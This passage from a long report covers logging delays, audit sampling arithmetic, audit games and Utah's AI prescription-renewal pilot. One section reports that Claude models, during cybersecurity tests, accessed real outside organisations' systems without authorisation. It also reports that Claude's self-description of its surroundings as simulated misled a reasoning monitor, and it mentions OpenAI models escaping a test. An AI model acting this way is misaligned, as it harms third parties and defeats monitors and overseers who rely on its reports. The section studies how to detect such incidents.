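Occasional waits are also much longer than the median. *Agent Flight Recorder* usually took microseconds to record an event, but the slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds, because the last event in each batch waits while the recorder signs a transaction for the public ledger. A live system could send that transaction in the background.

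Some published figures are only goals. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an IBM architect, sets a design target for groups of agents to reach agreement within 500 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Goujon reports no measurements, so the target is not evidence that such a system would be that fast.

### Waiting for the record, or not

A new log entry first sits in the computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. The operating system writes the entry to disk a little later, and a copy may eventually go to an outside holder. Synchronous logging holds the output back until its entry has reached a place the operator considers safe. With asynchronous logging, the output takes effect at once and the entry reaches that place later. Until it does, a crash can destroy the entry or an intruder can erase it.

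A system must either wait to release a decision until it has saved evidence of it, or risk a failure that leaves an action without a record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* argues that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this choice. Its prototype therefore issues a signed receipt with a field that shows whether the disk had confirmed the entry. If the entry is missing, an auditor who holds a receipt marked "not durable" knows that a crash, rather than tampering, could be the cause.

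The same paper measured both methods on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four simultaneous streams of requests. When the prototype signed each entry but did not wait for the disk, the median delay was 0.14 milliseconds and it handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for the disk raised the median to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity to about 240 requests a second. Most of that delay was queueing, because the prototype saves entries one at a time to keep them in order and each takes about 4 milliseconds. A single stream waited 4 milliseconds, and eight streams waited 32.

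The insurer would hardly ever have such a queue. It receives a claim every 8.6 seconds on average and, at 240 entries a second, could save a whole day's worth in 42 seconds. Synchronous logging seems the better choice, since it would delay the phone payment by only about 4 milliseconds. With asynchronous logging and a save every thirty seconds, a power cut could wipe out the entries for three or four claims that the insurer had already paid or refused.

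With synchronous logging, nothing can go out if the recorder's disk fails. The prototype stops accepting requests after a failed write, because skipping the entry would leave a gap in the sequence. An insurer that wants to keep paying claims through a disk failure therefore needs a second recorder.

The system can also crash after saving the entry but before sending the money. The log then contains a payment that never happened. This error is easier to discover than a completed payment missing from an asynchronous log, because the customer will ask for her money. A second entry, written after the bank confirms the transfer, would let the auditor see which payments went through.

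Waiting for each entry to be written to the insurer's own disk protects only against crashes. Someone who controls the computer can still rewrite a plain hash chain back to the last checkpoint, so to protect against intruders, the insurer has to move each entry, or at least a seal on it, out of their reach quickly.

### Shrinking the unprotected gap

Security researchers have studied recording delays in logs of operating-system activity, where a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second. Sending each entry to safe storage separately is slow because every transfer takes a fixed time to set up. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) found that a USB connection carried 41 times as much data per second in one-megabyte blocks as in 512-byte ones. Ordinary systems therefore send entries in batches every few tens of seconds, but an attacker may need only a few hundred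 milliseconds to delete them.

HardLog sends entries to a separate storage device that the main computer can add to but not erase. Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, the computer waits until the device has stored everything logged so far. Entries for routine events, such as reading a file, reach the device within 15 milliseconds while the computer keeps running. HardLog slowed a range of common programs, including a web browser and a database, by an average of 6.3%.

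Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long, because a simple attack run by Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* could tamper with memory in about 5 milliseconds. Their system, OmniLog, writes each entry to memory that the operating system cannot reach before letting the event proceed, then copies the entries to disk later. Because writing to memory is much faster than writing to disk, the average slowdown was only 3.2% on one common type of processor and 3.6% on another.

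Both designs need special hardware or privileged software beneath the operating system. WinSeal, the system Mishra and Sekar present in *Sealing the Window*, avoids this by sending entries over the network to a locked-down server. On ordinary Linux machines, it kept the gap between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a peak below 10 milliseconds. Logging slowed demanding test programs by 9.5% in total, or 15% with cryptographic seals that also expose tampering. The seals matter when the network fails, because entries then accumulate on the machine under attack.

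Mishra and Sekar also found that, on machines with little activity, an earlier logger of theirs left entries in a buffer for several seconds because the buffer filled slowly. The insurer's recorder would have very little activity, so if it sent entries in batches of 100, the first entry in each batch would wait about 14 minutes, and much longer at night. Using a timer to send all waiting entries every second would fix this.

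Another approach lets an intruder delete entries but makes the deletion detectable. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger that seals each entry the moment it appears and immediately replaces the key, much as Schneier and Kelsey proposed. The sealed entry can then stay in memory for about a second before going to disk. In seven stress tests, Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier tamper-evident loggers. Nitro never lost more than about 2% of its entries, while QuickLog2, one of the earlier loggers, dropped between 31% and 98% because it could not keep up.

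A log that drops entries under load is bad evidence even if nobody attacks it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an ordinary crash can also break the seals and set off a false tampering alarm, which an auditor may not be able to tell from a real one.

None of these researchers tested a log of insurance claims, and the slowdowns come from recording far more events than the insurer handles. HardLog's division of events into critical and routine would still suit an operator with a heavier load. The operator could wait until the record is safely stored before cancelling a policy or paying $200,000, and record routine steps, such as each database lookup, in the background.

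### A signed promise with a deadline

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, originally used a compromise between the two methods. A certificate issuer submits a certificate to a log, which immediately returns a signed, timestamped promise to include it within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) gives the usual period as 24 hours. The issuer can continue without waiting for the certificate to be included, and anyone with the promise can later check whether it was.

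Logs have repeatedly broken these promises. Slides from transparency.dev list missed deadlines in 2016 and 2024 and three more in 2025, as well as five cases between 2017 and 2025 in which logs never added certificates they had promised to include. Web browsers may stop trusting a log that misses its deadline, and the promises it issued for certificates then become worthless for new visitors. The slides recommend that a log return nothing until it has signed and stored a new checkpoint containing the entry. An overloaded log would then respond more slowly instead of issuing promises it can't meet.

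Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, now runs logs of this kind. The software collects submissions and adds them to the log every second, and each submitter waits until its entry is added. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* gives this wait as about 700 milliseconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) describes the effective merge delay as zero. So the best-known users of signed promises have been moving back to synchronous logging, with an average wait of less than a second.

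For pre-approved outputs, an independent record holder could make the promise. The insurer would send it the record of the phone claim and get back a signature over the record's hash, the time and a one-hour deadline. The insurer could then pay at once and send the customer the promise with the decision. If the entry was not in the log by the deadline, the promise would prove that the holder had failed. A late entry can also leave evidence. A contributor to *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, a discussion among people who monitor certificate logs, argues that a signed checkpoint covering overdue entries is enough to prove a breach.

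But the promise contains only a hash, so it could not replace a record lost when the holder's computer failed. The insurer should keep each record until it has seen proof that the record is in the log, and resubmit the record if necessary. Someone other than the insurer, perhaps the company that runs its web form, should also collect the promises.

An hour's delay in logging doesn't hurt an audit that starts days later, but it gives a dishonest log holder an hour to decide which entries to leave out. Leaving out an entry is risky for the holder if someone else has a copy of its promise to record that entry.

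The table compares the insurer's options, assuming a plain hash chain with hourly checkpoints and an honest outside holder:

| Method | Added wait per claim | Entries a crash could destroy | Entries an intruder at the insurer could erase unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, saved every 30 seconds | Under a millisecond | Three or four | Up to 417 |
| Synchronous, on the insurer's disk | About 4 milliseconds | None | Up to 417 |
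| Synchronous, with an outside holder that adds entries every second | About 0.7 seconds | None | None |
| Promise from an outside holder, due within an hour | One exchange of messages | Up to 417 if the insurer keeps no copies | None if a third party keeps the promises |

Even the slowest of these options would pay the phone claim in under three seconds on average, so the insurer might as well choose it unless it has promised customers an answer within two seconds.

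### Where speed and auditability conflict

Recording is too slow for some systems. A vehicle that has to brake within 10 milliseconds can't wait 16 milliseconds for a disk to save the entry, although it could put the entry in protected memory first, as OmniLog does. An operator that makes 10,000 decisions a second would overload a recorder that saves 240 a second. Saving a hundred entries at a time would solve most of that problem, but each entry would wait slightly longer.

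People are much harder to speed up, and the time they spend reading is often the smaller part of the delay. If claims arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as

T = s ÷ (1 − u),

where s is the average time a review takes and u is the share of the working day the reviewer is busy. (The formula assumes that review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones.) The two adjusters who share 80 irreversible outputs a day, at ten minutes apiece, would each be busy for 400 of the 480 minutes in a working day, or 83% of the time, and the average output would take an hour to get through a ten-minute review. If volume rose by a tenth, the average would rise to two hours. An output that arrived on Friday evening would wait until Monday in any case.

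If He and Yu's control layer handled the insurer's claims, it would be busy for 12.4 milliseconds out of every 8.6 seconds. It would be idle more than 99.8% of the time, so almost no claim would have to wait for another.

An automated gate can still cause long delays by sending too many outputs to people. Aegis can hold an action until a person decides, and the 8.3 milliseconds does not include that wait. At its false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the insurer's gate would wrongly stop about 120 of the 10,000 claims it checks each day. If each of those waited an hour for an adjuster, the average delay across all claims would be 43 seconds, roughly 5,000 times the gate's own delay. Halving the false alarms would save far more time than making the software faster.

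Some checks are slow because the facts are not yet available. Before paying for a lost suitcase, the insurer may need to hear from the airline, which could take a week. It can pay before the airline replies and perhaps have to ask for the money back, or it can make an honest customer wait.

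## How many errors a delayed audit finds, and how soon

An insurer that pays claims before auditing them has to accept the wrong payments it makes before an auditor notices a fault. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of their number, and suggests that how long claims wait for an auditor can matter more than how many the auditor reads.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors read n claims picked at random and find nothing wrong. There may still be errors among the claims they didn't read. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly

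3 ÷ n,

so the auditors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is lower than this. After 250 clean reviews the upper limit is 1.2%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. With 10,000 claims a day, 0.3% would still mean 30 errors a day. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, the auditors would need 6,000 clean reviews.

The rule is accurate only if auditors recognise every error they read. If they catch only 80%, then 1,000 clean reviews count as only 800, and the limit rises to about 0.38%. A regulator can measure the catch rate by secretly adding claims with known errors to those the auditors review. If auditors catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their long-run catch rate probably lies between 71% and 87%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

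A clean sample is also evidence only about the version of the system that produced it, so the count of clean outputs should restart at zero when the insurer updates its AI. An operator can have people review every output at first, then a smaller share as clean results accumulate. Utah's prescription pilot does this in phases.

### From the first error to the first detection

Suppose a new fault makes the insurer's AI get one claim in 2,000 wrong, which is five errors a day. The auditors read a random 10% of claims, catch 80% of the errors they read, and reach each claim seven days after the decision. On average, 0.5 of the five daily errors fall into the sample and the auditors recognise 0.4. The AI therefore takes an average of 2.5 days to make an error that the auditors will catch, and they read it seven days later. They catch the first error after about 9.5 days, when about 47 errors have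 taken effect.

With N claims a day, an error rate p, a sampled share s, a catch rate c and a review delay of d days, the average time to the first detection is

T = 1 ÷ (N × p × s × c) + d.

Multiplying by the N × p errors made each day gives the number of errors by then:

E = 1 ÷ (s × c) + N × p × d.

In the example, E is 12.5 + 35. The AI makes an average of 12.5 errors before it makes one that the auditors will catch, and 35 more take effect while that claim waits in the queue. The table changes one number at a time:

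| Change to the example | Days to first detection | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Auditors read 1% of claims | 32 | 160 |
| Auditors read 20% of claims | 8.3 | 41.3 |
| Auditors read every claim | 7.3 | 36.3 |
| Auditors catch every error they read | 9 | 45 |
| Auditors read claims after one day | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| The fault affects one claim in 200 | 7.3 | 362.5 |
| The fault affects one claim in 20,000 | 32 | 16 |

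Reading a tenth of the claims the next day prevents more errors than reading all of them a week late, and it takes far less work. At two minutes a claim, doubling the sample would add 33 hours of work every day and prevent about six errors per fault. Cutting the delay from seven days to one would prevent 30 errors per fault and require a one-time effort of 200 hours to clear a backlog of 6,000 claims.

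Auditors who read claims after a day would miss complaints and returned payments that arrive later. After a month, they could recheck any sampled claim with new activity since the first review.

These figures are averages. About one time in twenty, the first detection would take more than two weeks, and over 70 errors would be in effect by then. The auditors might also dismiss the first error as a one-off. If they investigate only after finding a second, the averages rise to 12 days and 60 errors, and the fault continues after that until somebody repairs it.

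Sampling works because faults repeat. If the AI makes a serious error only once, the auditors have an 8% chance of catching it, however long they have, because they sample 10% of claims and catch 80% of the serious errors in that sample. But once they understand a repeated fault, they can search the whole log, including the 90% they didn't sample, for claims with the same problem.

### Sealing the record before drawing the sample

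An insurer that knew which claims the auditors would read could take special care with those and neglect the rest. If it found out after making the decisions but before sealing the log, it could correct the selected entries. The recorder should therefore close the day's log and send the regulator a checkpoint before anyone draws the sample.

The draw could use that evening's lottery numbers. For each entry, the auditor hashes the lottery numbers together with the entry's position in the log, and reads the entry if the result falls in the lowest tenth of all possible values. Nobody could have predicted the selection, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the auditor read the right entries.

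The random number has to come from outside the insurer. If the selection depended only on the log's contents, the insurer could change a harmless detail, such as a timestamp, and recompute the selection until the bad claims fell outside it. If the log contained five errors, a 10% sample would miss all of them 59% of the time, so the insurer would usually succeed within two tries. Hiding fifty errors would take about 200 tries, which a computer could make in seconds.

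Audit dates need to be as secret as the choice of claims. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports on itself twelve times while an auditor checks four of the reports. When the firm knew which four, it reported those honestly and overstated the other eight by five percentage points, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor chose four rounds at random and kept them secret, a firm that overstated every report lasted an average of 1.3 rounds, and one that guessed at the schedule lasted 2.1. The simulation shows how the loophole works, but because Burnat and Davidson wrote the cheating strategies themselves, it doesn't measure how often real firms use it.

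A firm can also escape by supplying less evidence. The simulated auditor objects only if the reported rate m differs from the true rate by more than

1.96 × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ n),

where n is the number of cases behind the report. For a reported rate of 50% based on 1,000 cases, this margin is 3.1 percentage points, so an overstatement of five points stands out. With 100 cases the margin is 9.8 points, and the same overstatement passes every time, however often the auditor looks. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the trick at the first audit, although it would also flag a firm that honestly had only 100. The regulator should set the sample size for the same reason, and not leave it to the insurer.

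A field experiment in Chile suggests that people exploit predictable inspections. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries regulator during a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at unpredictable times, and the researchers sent mystery shoppers to check whether the fish was still for sale. Vendors hid their hake, or put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August. Unpredictable visits cut sales much more than predictable ones. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner and cheated more effectively.

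The mystery shoppers found hidden fish that would not have appeared in the inspectors' own reports. An insurance regulator could similarly file test claims, some valid and some not, and see how the insurer handles them.

*Statistical Constraints* (2014), a computing paper on scheduling, describes a "memoryless" inspection plan, in which the chance of an inspection today is the same whether the last one was yesterday or a month ago. Those being inspected therefore have no routine to learn. In the paper's example, inspections come every five days on average, and the software rejects any plan whose intervals fail a statistical test for this pattern. About one interval in twenty would last longer than 15 days, so a regulator may want to set a maximum interval as well.

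### Reading the risky claims first

Auditors can find more errors in the same number of claims if they know where errors are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's daily claims come from new customers and contain three of the five errors, while the other 9,000 contain two. If the auditors read 600 of the new customers' claims and 400 of the rest, rather than 10% of each group, they would catch about 1.5 errors a day instead of 0.4. The first detection would come after 7.7 days instead of 9.5, and most of that wait would still be the seven-day queue.

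If the auditors have misjudged the risk, this method does worse than a plain random sample. If all five errors were among the 9,000 ordinary claims, the first detection would take 12.6 days, and 63 errors would have taken effect by then. The auditors should therefore always read some claims from every group, and more than a few from each if the AI is new and nobody knows how it fails.

The results also need weighting, because the auditors read 60% of the new customers' claims but only 4.4% of the ordinary claims. Each error they find stands for about 1.7 errors among the new customers' claims and 22.5 among the ordinary ones. Without these weights, the insurer would badly misjudge its overall error rate, and the 3 ÷ n rule would not apply.

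### Audit games

Accidental errors, such as a misread expiry date, don't depend on how auditors search for them. But customers who file false claims can learn which kinds get through, and an insurer with something to hide can learn where the auditors don't look. Researchers study this kind of contest with models called audit games.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, describe a hospital that wants to stop employees from snooping in patients' records. The hospital decides how likely it is to audit each kind of access and how severely it punishes violations. The employee knows both and chooses the violation that benefits them most. Blocki and colleagues assume the policy is public because a good safeguard should work even when everyone knows its design. The draw can still be secret, since the insurer's regulator can announce that it will read 10% of claims without saying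 which ones.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply a similar model to people who make false statements to get benefits or credit. The expected gain from a false statement is

payment − (chance of an audit × penalty).

Cheating therefore stops being profitable when the chance of an audit reaches the payment divided by the penalty. For a false claim of 240 dollars and a 10% sample, the penalty, including repayment, must be at least 2,400 dollars. If the auditors catch only 80% of the false claims they read, it must be at least 3,000 dollars. Das and colleagues mention that Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay it plus a fee of up to 100 dollars. At the maximum fee, auditing about 5% of drivers would be enough to deter evasion of a five-dollar toll.

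A rational cheat makes whichever false claims pay best, so the auditor has to make every kind equally unattractive. If the penalty is a flat 2,400 dollars and auditors miss nothing, deterring a false claim for 120 dollars takes a 5% chance of an audit, and deterring one for 480 dollars takes a 20% chance. The auditor therefore has a reason to read a greater share of the larger claims, even if honest errors are no more common among them.

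Harsher penalties could replace only some audits. Blocki and colleagues count punishment itself as a loss, because heavy fines can make a workplace fearful and less productive. An insurer might also stop looking for honest mistakes, its own or its customers', if it feared ruinous fines for them.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, some of whom lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If only one of the insurer's auditors can read medical reports, and she checks 20 of the 500 that arrive each day, a medical report's chance of being audited is 4%, no matter how many other auditors check phone claims.

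Das and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the audit rates after seeing which claims come in, partly because no single claimant can noticeably change the overall pattern. That assumption is reasonable for 10,000 customers, but an insurer reporting on itself controls the whole pattern, so a regulator can't use the result to decide whether to adapt its audits of the insurer.

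### When audit evidence goes stale

By the time auditors check a decision, the system or its surroundings may have changed. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether old audit results still justify letting software act alone.

In Deng's setting, a model gives every payment a fraud score. Payments with low scores could go through automatically, those with high scores could be blocked automatically, and analysts decide the rest. The company audits a random share of all payments and waits for the results, since disputes and investigations take time. It may approve payments below a given score automatically only if

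U + L × age ≤ the highest acceptable fraud rate.

U is a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate among the audited payments, age is their average age in days, and L is the fastest daily rise in fraud that the company considers possible. Older evidence therefore counts for less. If no score passes the test, analysts continue to make the decisions.

In the study's record for one day of online payments, the evidence consisted of 6,643 audits with 85 errors (1.28%), and the audited payments were 15.21 days old on average. An ordinary 95% interval would put the upper bound near 1.6%, but Deng's estimate was 1.906% because the method tests many scores on many days and has to allow for results that look good by chance. The estimate was just under the company's limit of 2%, so the software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the automatic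 approvals. Fraud was later found in 41 of the 2,777 (1.48%).

This approval assumed that fraud was not rising. The margin was only 0.094 percentage points, which allows for a rise of about 0.006 points a day over 15.21 days. If the company had thought a rise of 0.007 points a day possible, the same audits would not have justified automatic approval at that score, although a stricter score might still have passed.

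Nobody can calculate L from the audits alone. Deng proves this by imagining two worlds with identical audit records. In one, all of today's unchecked decisions are right, and in the other they are all wrong. An auditor with only the old results can't tell the two apart, so any statement about today's error rate needs an assumption about how fast things can change. This assumption makes a large difference on the online payments, where software could approve an average of 84.4% with no allowance for change, but only 5.4% when Deng allowed the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 points a day.

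Slow results have a similar effect. On European card payments with a 10% audit rate, the evidence supported automation 25.4% of the time when results came immediately and 2.9% when they took seven hours. More auditing helps only up to a point, because audits use the same analysts that automation is supposed to free. With a three-day delay on the online payments, people had to review 27.0% of payments at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%.

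Deng simulated the audits and the delays on public data, so the study can't show how real analysts would behave. The insurer can still use the reasoning. If a storm has brought in thousands of unusual claims this week, a thousand clean reviews of last week's claims are little evidence that this week's are also free of errors.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 stored runs

In July 2026, Anthropic in effect ran a delayed audit of its own safety tests. The company has its Claude models attempt simulated break-ins to measure their hacking ability, and it keeps a transcript of every run. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Anthropic then searched its own transcripts for anything similar.

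Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to be sealed off, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

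The review began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. It notified its partner and the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account that Thursday. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months before anyone found it. The search took two days. In the formula for the insurer, almost all of the exposure window was d, the wait before somebody reads the record. Complaints would not have shortened that wait, because the victims who responded didn't know they had anything to complain about.

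Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling was a poor way to find these incidents because they occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Reviewers who found no incidents in a random sample of 1,000 could have concluded only that fewer than about 420 of all the runs had gone wrong.

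Searching every transcript worked better because the reviewers knew what to look for and could use software to find it. Even at two minutes per transcript, which is far too little for runs that can last more than ten hours, people would have needed 4,700 hours to read them all. An insurer could likewise use software to check every past claim for known faults, such as a payment after the policy's expiry date, and reserve its random sample for faults nobody has thought of.

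The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Sampling formulas don't account for records missing from the list being sampled, so the insurer's auditor should check that list against an independent count of claims before sampling from it.

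Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but by the same reasoning that gives the 3 ÷ n rule, the catch rate could still be as low as 47%. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of AI agents hacking outsiders.

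Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up and said Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. A regulator that receives a report within days of a discovery should therefore expect the explanation to change.

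Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one, because the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor also treated this as true. A human auditor could make the same mistake, and would do better to start with the network logs, which the model doesn't write.

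## Utah's prescription pilot: moving review from before release to after it

Utah scheduled its later reviews in advance, whereas Anthropic searched its transcripts only after another company had disclosed an incident. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that the state had approved a twelve-month trial of an AI that renews prescriptions, made by the startup Doctronic. Physicians first check the AI's decisions before they take effect, then check them afterwards, and eventually check only a sample. Doctronic is the operator, and the regulator is Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

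### What the AI may renew

Utah law allows only licensed people to prescribe, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, though it is still titled a draft. The Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms.

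The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original and the drug is on a list of 192. The list includes blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the details against Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy, labeled as AI-produced. If Surescripts shows a different dose, or the case looks complex or risky, the AI passes it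 to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

A renewal is a pre-approved output because a clinician once chose the drug for the patient and the state has approved the class. Neither approval establishes whether the drug still suits the patient.

### Three phases of review

The agreement sets out these phases:

| Phase | Who is covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
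| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals, monthly |

Published accounts disagree about what the number 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, reported it as 250 patients, which matches the signed text. Medical Economics (2026) reported it as 250 decisions in each drug class, which doesn't match that text but is close to the current rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move.

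The other disagreement is about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Sampling starts only in phase three.

Counting by group is an improvement. Under the old rule, the first 250 patients might have included very few people taking blood thinners, since only five of the 192 drugs are in that class. Blood thinners could then have been released without prior review partly because of a good record on allergy tablets. If the new groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class has moved to review after release.

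The agreement lists the rates Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce does set pass marks for a sister pilot by Legion Health, requiring more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

The agreement also does not say how soon physicians must complete the reviews in phase two. Suppose the pilot grew to 100 renewals a day, one in 200 was unsafe, and physicians recognised 80% of the unsafe ones they read. If they read every case the next day, about two unsafe renewals would have gone out by the time they caught one. In phase three, a monthly review would reach each sampled case after about 15 days on average. With a 10% sample, physicians would take 40 days to catch the first unsafe renewal, and about 20 would have gone out by then. With a 5% sample,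 they would take 65 days, and about 33 would have gone out. Many patients on a 30-day supply would have finished it before the first unsafe renewal was caught.

### Records, reports and the power to stop

Doctronic must log every decision point and make the log available for review. The agreement has a general clause on checking the integrity of information, but it doesn't require a tamper-evident log, an outside copy or a minimum storage period. It also exempts the AI from a rule requiring telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, so a patient may have no copy of the exchange that led to a renewal.

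The Office could find renewals missing from Doctronic's log by comparing it with pharmacies' own records of the prescriptions they receive. This would not find missing refusals, because a refusal creates no record at a pharmacy, just as the insurer's refusals create none at its bank.

Every month, Doctronic has to report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed. It also sends redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. The agreement doesn't prevent the company from drawing that sample itself.

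Doctronic must also report complaints and any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement sets no deadline for these reports and doesn't require the company to look for adverse outcomes. If a patient went to hospital with a bad reaction and never told Doctronic, the company would have nothing to report. Doctronic must submit a final report on harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the pilot's end.

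The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection from enforcement. The Office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the Division. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate.

A physician's name appears on every renewal, but in the agreement the Division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role was to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue. The FAQ assures patients that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Division's promise.

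### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases where the AI had recommended it.

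For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | One wanted more information, the other did not | 43 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the objections, which could raise the score but never lower it. The second physician overruled about two-thirds of them, so physicians evidently disagree a good deal about borderline cases. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that only one physician saw.

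The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, they might not have known about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which reviewers could then check the AI's account against.

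Fierce Healthcare also called the sample small. If it had been 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the long-run rate behind the 91% could be from 86% to 94%. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. The tasks were different, but the gap between the two scores is a reason not to use a score on one task to predict performance on the other.

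Some early evidence about harm is reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither the company nor the public had told the Office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

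All these results come from phase one, when the physicians still checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The low level of harm therefore reflects their work as well as the AI's.

### The Medical Board's demand and the Office's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision in which somebody has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. The Board warned that patients who go without this review "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

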